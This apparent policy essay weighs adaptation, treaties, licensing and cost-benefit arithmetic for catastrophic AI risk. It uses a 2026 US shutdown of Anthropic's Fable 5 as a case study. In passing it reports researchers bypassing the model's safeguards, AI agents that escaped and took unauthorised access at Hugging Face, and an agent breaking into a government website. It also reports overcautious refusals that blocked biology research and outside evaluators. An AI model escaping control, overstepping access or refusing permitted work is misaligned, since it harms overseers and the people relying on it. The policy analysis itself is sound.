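- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to protect the network.
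- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, with spare equipment, rapid repairs and compensation.

Adaptation also lets people keep the benefits of AI. Training a model without virology so that it cannot help terrorists would also prevent it from helping medical students with the subject.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI. They accept that governments may still be able to restrict the few most advanced models at any given time, even when older abilities are widely available. RAND's tests have since supported their warning that people with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* has a similar aim and combines restricting dangerous abilities with actively helping defenders adopt them.

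Adaptation's hardest problem is that defence may not keep up with attack. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, reports a RAND team's conclusion that biology currently favours the attacker, since a single pathogen that slips through could cause a global catastrophe. Defenders have more money and better access to tools and knowledge, but cheaper biotechnology and AI could reduce that advantage. Adaptation is therefore a more convincing plan for software than for disease.

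A cap on training might delay a dangerous ability by one to four years, but RAND's hardest adaptation measures would take more than four. Even if the cap worked, the delay might end before those defences were ready, especially if governments waited for the cap before they started building them.

### Which measures need other countries

Vaccines, software repairs and spare generators protect the country that pays for them, whatever its neighbours do. But screening and verified access are only as strong as the rules in the least strict country, because a terrorist who cannot order DNA from a careful company can try one in a country with no screening law. RAND found that several of its nine measures would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone. The measures best suited to stopping a small actor before an attack are also the ones that most need other countries to take part,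 which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid binding international rules.

Screening DNA orders would be a better subject for a first treaty than AI training. It would not require the United States or China to give up a lead in AI, and inspectors could check a company by placing a test order. Both governments have reason to fear a pandemic, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as beginning to agree on the narrow question of the most catastrophic dangers. A treaty could build on Resolution 1540, which already obliges states to control materials related to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker basis because it predates current AI and is poorly suited to the new problems, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

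Verified access also needs a rule on development. A treaty could require every developer to check its users, but the checks would achieve little if any company could publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. States would have to agree on what tests a company must run before releasing such weights and when to forbid the release. The narrower measures also wouldn't make a company contain its agents during training. Software repairs would limit the damage if an agent escaped, and liability would give the company a reason to be careful, but neither would let an outsider inspect a test before it went wrong.

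The narrower measures therefore greatly weaken the case for capping all large training runs if the aim is only to stop malicious actors. They do not replace binding rules on releasing dangerous weights or containing unreleased models.

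## What binding rules would cost

The third question of the proportionality test is whether a binding rule reduces risk enough to justify what people give up for it. A rule could fail on this question even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe more than any milder measure would.

### How much risk a rule has to remove

A rule is worth its yearly cost C if the yearly probability of catastrophe that it removes, multiplied by the harm H, exceeds C. Dividing the cost by the harm gives the break-even point, the smallest reduction in probability that would pay for the rule:

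p₀ − p₁ = C ÷ H.

Suppose a rule costs the world $100 billion a year, a little under 0.1% of world output, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm (ten million deaths at $1 million each). To justify its cost, the rule must reduce the annual risk of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. If the annual risk without the rule is only half a percentage point, even a rule that eliminated the risk would not be worth $100 billion a year.

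These figures are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with H.

| Harm (H) | What it could represent | Yearly reduction needed if C is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | One million deaths at $1 million each | 10 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | Ten million deaths at $1 million each | 1 point |
| $100 trillion | Ten million deaths at $10 million each | 0.1 points |
| $600 trillion | Half of world output lost for ten years | 0.017 points, or one chance in 6,000 |
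| $8,000 trillion | Eight billion deaths at $1 million each | 0.001 points, or one chance in 80,000 |

American regulators have often valued a life at more than $10 million. If a life is valued at $10 million instead of $1 million, a rule needs to save only a tenth as many lives to justify the same cost, even with no new evidence about AI. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at roughly the loss of half of world output for a decade.

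The reduction in risk is even harder to estimate than the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that cost-benefit analysis does not work for AI risk. An insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. For AI catastrophes there is no record of comparable events and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

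They are right about the estimates, but some decisions don't need a precise one, because a cheaper rule has to remove less risk to justify its cost. Suppose one forecaster thinks a rule would remove two percentage points of risk a year, and another thinks it would remove 0.02. With the harm, H, at $10 trillion, a rule that costs $100 billion has to remove one point, so they will disagree about it. If it costs $1 billion, it has to remove only 0.01 points, so both should support it.

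### When the harm is extinction

The method works badly once H includes human extinction. Some people count not only the eight billion people alive today but also everyone who might have lived in the future, which can make H thousands of times larger. If H were a thousand times the largest figure in the table, the $100 billion rule would justify its cost by reducing the annual chance of extinction by only one in 80 million, which nobody can distinguish from no reduction.

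With H that large, the same calculation can justify opposite policies. A single international laboratory for frontier models might lower the risk of extinction by one in 80 million, or raise it by as much. By this calculation, the laboratory would be required in the first case and forbidden in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise warn that the effects of such policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. The possibility of extinction is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but putting a number on it is not enough to decide which rule to adopt.

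### Late medicines and refused scientists

Delay can also cause deaths. In the first example of the proportionality test, a rule saved 10,000 lives a year on average. If that rule also caused a six-month delay to a medicine that saves 100,000 people a year, 50,000 people would die during the delay, and the rule would take five years to save as many. Nobody knows how many such medicines frontier AI will produce. A rule might also delay a medicine by less than it delays the model, since clinical trials take years anyway.

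Refusing to help with biology can block beneficial work as well as harmful work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it thinks biology and medicine are where AI could do the most good. In August it reported that it had cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. It still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The same research can often be used to heal or to harm. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

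This was one company's decision, and a biologist could try a competitor's model. A treaty that made every developer refuse would remove that option for terrorists, as intended, but also for everyone else, which is its main drawback.

Safeguards can also obstruct the outside testing that most proposed treaties rely on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators withheld confidential questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic had also put hidden limits on the model's help with frontier AI development. After open-source researchers and safety experts objected, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026).

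Some of these drawbacks have lessened with practice. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the newer version wrongly blocks 60 per cent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, and that the company has set up an access programme for biology with the US government. If a treaty's text had specified the original filters, its members would have had to agree to each correction.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

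The best recent example of a rule that went too far is the American order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June, using the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and that the government acted within about a day. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

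Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Two weeks later, the government let certain American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

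The order seems to have removed very little risk. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is true, an attacker could have used another model, so p₀ − p₁ was close to zero and almost any cost was too high. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

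Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government had not published the order and that most accounts of it were secondhand. One report, based on a single source, suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos 5, but Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

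The order overshot because it applied to a group whose members the company could not identify. Export controls also suit things that cross a border, such as a machine or a file. If someone in Paris queries a model running in the United States, it isn't clear what has been exported. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls on AI normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, but this order cut off the whole service for a class of users.

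Supporters of binding rules can also learn from this episode. Rasser thinks the government used a blunt tool because it had no standing process for judging such risks. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

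An international process might have been slower to correct the mistake. One government imposed this order and lifted it within three weeks. If several governments had needed to agree before lifting it, a rival government could have withheld its agreement to keep the model offline.

### Rules that are hard to undo

In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* as a warning against restricting a useful technology because criminals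 might use it.

The restrictions were a mistake that one country could correct by itself. Leaving a treaty is harder because a state may have to give notice or lose benefits that other members provide. If the rule expired after a fixed period, as Finke recommends, governments would have to decide whether they still wanted it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that one restriction will lead to another. If limits on chips fail to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments may want to restrict open weights, then require approval for every new model, and perhaps control researchers' travel. They ask supporters to say where they would stop. This is a reasonable demand, and a treaty can meet it better than a series of emergency orders because its limits are written down before anyone has to comply.

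### Watching everyone

Controlling developers would not stop every dangerous individual. Bostrom argues that civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be safe from any invention that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone made the invention. He expects even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance to accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

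A system that screened everyone for would-be attackers could burden millions of innocent people and still fail. Suppose that one person in a million is planning a catastrophic attack, or 8,000 people worldwide, and that the system detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter, and still miss 80 plotters, any one of whom might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whoever ran the system could also use it against political opponents.

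As long as only a few companies can build frontier models, inspectors could enforce the rules by watching data centres and the people who work there, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone. If a few chips eventually become enough to train a dangerous model, though, enforcing the same limits would mean searching homes and offices. A treaty could avoid this by ending its limits on training at that point and relying on other defences.

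Bostrom also lists narrower measures against biological attacks. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, instead of people buying their own machines. Such measures protect against fewer dangers, but they would not affect most people's privacy. Verified access to AI models would also reduce users' privacy, since companies would have to collect sensitive information such as their nationality, employer and professional credentials, as Biometric Update points out.

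### A few people with a licence

Binding rules meant to stop a few people from harming everyone could also concentrate control of AI. If governments licensed only a few developers, a few people would control the most powerful models, and a few officials would choose those people. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, already thinks that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", according to CNA's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He wants governments to regulate these men, but a badly designed licence would protect them from competitors.

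In the earlier example of ten developers with a yearly risk of 1 per cent each, the total risk was 9.6 per cent. Licensing only two of them would cut this to 2 per cent. But suppose that, without competitors, each of the two became more careless or more tempted to abuse its position, and its yearly risk rose to 5 per cent. The total would be 9.8 per cent, slightly more than with ten developers. The figures are invented, but they show that having fewer developers makes people safer only if the remaining ones behave well.

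Licensing could reduce competition even without a cap on the number of licences, because broad requirements before release burden small developers most. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. They also expect safety research to suffer, because only the licensed companies' researchers would have the access it requires.

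A government could misuse the power to grant licences. Rasser recounts that Anthropic had asked for restrictions on the use of its models, and that in March 2026 the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Whoever was right in that dispute, the government would have had much more leverage over Anthropic if it could have refused the company a licence.

Rules can require safety without limiting the number of developers. Competition can survive if every company that passes the tests may release its model and small companies can afford the tests. Separating the body that tests models from the one that decides on their release would also help, as would letting companies appeal to a court. A single international laboratory for the most powerful models would carry the greatest risk of concentrating power.

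### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the arithmetic are part of a broader view that AI is a powerful but normal technology, which will spread through the economy slowly enough for societies to adapt. They want governments to invest in resilience, which is much like the adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues propose. They think limiting powerful AI to a few hands is hard to enforce and draws attention away from better defences. They also make the moral objection that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

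In their later essay, they call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts before harm has appeared, burdens people not responsible for it, and bypasses the normal government process. By those standards, the Fable 5 order was very extraordinary.

The incidents of 2026 weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They wrote in April 2025 that a country that failed to regulate AI adoption would suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, but an American company's agent has since broken into an Australian government website. They also expected that people would give a system access to important decisions only after it had proved reliable, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly discussing how organisations adopt finished products, so their argument applies less to accidents that happen while a company is still testing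 a model.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* repeats the project's forecast of a profound jump in AI's abilities within two to ten years. Criminals need not adopt AI slowly even if businesses do, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works.

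A limit on development would also do less harm if adoption is slow. Hospitals and companies that need years to make use of a new model lose less when it arrives six months late.

On milder measures, Narayanan and Kapoor are much closer to supporters of binding rules. They favour transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more international cooperation. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly modest intervention. They mainly oppose licences and bans on open-weight models.

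### Objections from Washington

The libertarian Cato Institute fears that lawmakers will regulate AI too early and in too much detail. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its analyst Londono (2026) sees the White House's voluntary accord as a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions unanswered. He warns that rules written in advance can be too prescriptive and that licensing also has pitfalls. These worries are serious because AI changes so quickly that a law could require a test that no longer measures anything useful.

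But the lack of a rule left Anthropic subject in June to a sudden order under criteria that nobody had published. Voluntary promises also give companies little reason to slow down. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, presents the objections of a former official at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. The law requires the committee's security agreements to be verifiable and enforceable, but the accord mostly says what companies "should" do. A treaty could partly answer Londono by making testing a fixed duty and letting a technical body update the tests.

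The Trump administration mainly objects to international control. Kratsios told the Security Council in September that there was "not a reason to pause" development or constrain it with new global structures (News, *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence*, 2026). He argued that each country's representatives should regulate on behalf of their own people. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Trump told reporters why he did not want closer cooperation with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

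Kratsios has a point about democracy, since Americans can vote out their lawmakers but not an international regulator. But people in other countries can't vote out American lawmakers either, and in June they lost access to Fable 5 because of an American decision. The administration also points to existing law enforcement tools, but these are mostly used after a crime, which would be too late to prevent an epidemic.

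The lead over China that Trump cites does not protect Americans from an accident at an American company. It may also be a reason to negotiate now, while the United States has more to offer. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a consensus-based global framework soon. That statement commits China to little, and only negotiations could show what limits it would accept.

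### Acting before proof

Several members of the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September against apocalyptic rhetoric. "Investing in fear is not that helpful," said Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing to worry about. They are right that fear can lead to bad policy, and failed predictions of doom could make people ignore a later true warning.

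Their warning is about how people talk about the danger, so it doesn't show that the danger is small. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, objected to shouting but wanted a rational discussion that included the severity of the risks. The panel called the Hugging Face escape "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, Biometric Update reports. Türk went further, warning governments and AI developers in a letter that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)).

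When harm is irreversible, the precautionary principle gives a reason to act before there is proof. Under the version that states adopted for the environment in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments can repeal AI rules if the danger turns out to be small, though people will have lost money and time, but they cannot reverse deaths that result from waiting. Waiting for proof also makes little sense if the proof may be the disaster itself. Governments also have to allow time for negotiation, so they would need to start work on a treaty that takes four years to negotiate at least four years before it is needed.

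Measures taken under the precautionary principle should be cost-effective, so applying it still requires comparing costs. The principle also applies to the rules themselves, because a worldwide surveillance system or a monopoly on powerful AI could be very hard to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for it, especially where less restrictive alternatives exist. Precaution therefore supports rules that impose small burdens and are easy to repeal much better than it supports sweeping ones.

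Some supporters of slowing down share these doubts. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder.

### What each kind of rule would cost

The yearly costs in this table are invented, and H is again $10 trillion.

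| Rule | Yearly cost | Risk it must remove each year | Main burdens | How easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $100 million | 0.001 points | Staff time; leaks of secrets or unrepaired flaws | Easy |
| Testing duties | $5 billion | 0.05 points | Later releases; fixed costs for small developers | Fairly easy, if the tests are not in the treaty itself |
| Cap on training | $100 billion | 1 point | Later medicines and other benefits; inspections | Harder, because states may fear a race when it ends |
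| Ban on frontier development | $1 trillion | 10 points | Loss of most future gains; limits on research; forceful enforcement | Hardest, if states must first agree that development is safe |

Incident reporting has only minor drawbacks as long as the reports stay confidential until the victims have fixed the flaws and prosecutors don't use the reports to punish companies that report promptly.

The losses from mandatory testing would depend mostly on who has the burden of proof when the results are unclear. If developers had to prove safety, the rule would keep 80 of the 100 models in the earlier example off the market and could cause nearly as much loss as a ban. If auditors had to prove danger, the losses would be much smaller, but some dangerous models might get through.

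A cap would make everyone, including people who have never trained a model, wait longer for what larger models could do. A cap that cost $100 billion a year would cost $400 billion over four years, and by then better training methods might let developers reach the ability it was meant to prevent, despite the cap.

If each death is valued at $1 million, a ban that costs $1 trillion a year would be very hard to justify by the danger of an attack that killed ten million people, since it would have to lower the annual risk of one by ten percentage points. Scher and colleagues defend their ban mainly because they fear extinction. At the same value per death, a ban that prevents the loss of eight billion people has to lower the annual risk of extinction by only about one in 8,000. Whether a ban is worth its cost therefore depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is without one, and forecasters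 have less evidence about that probability than about any other.
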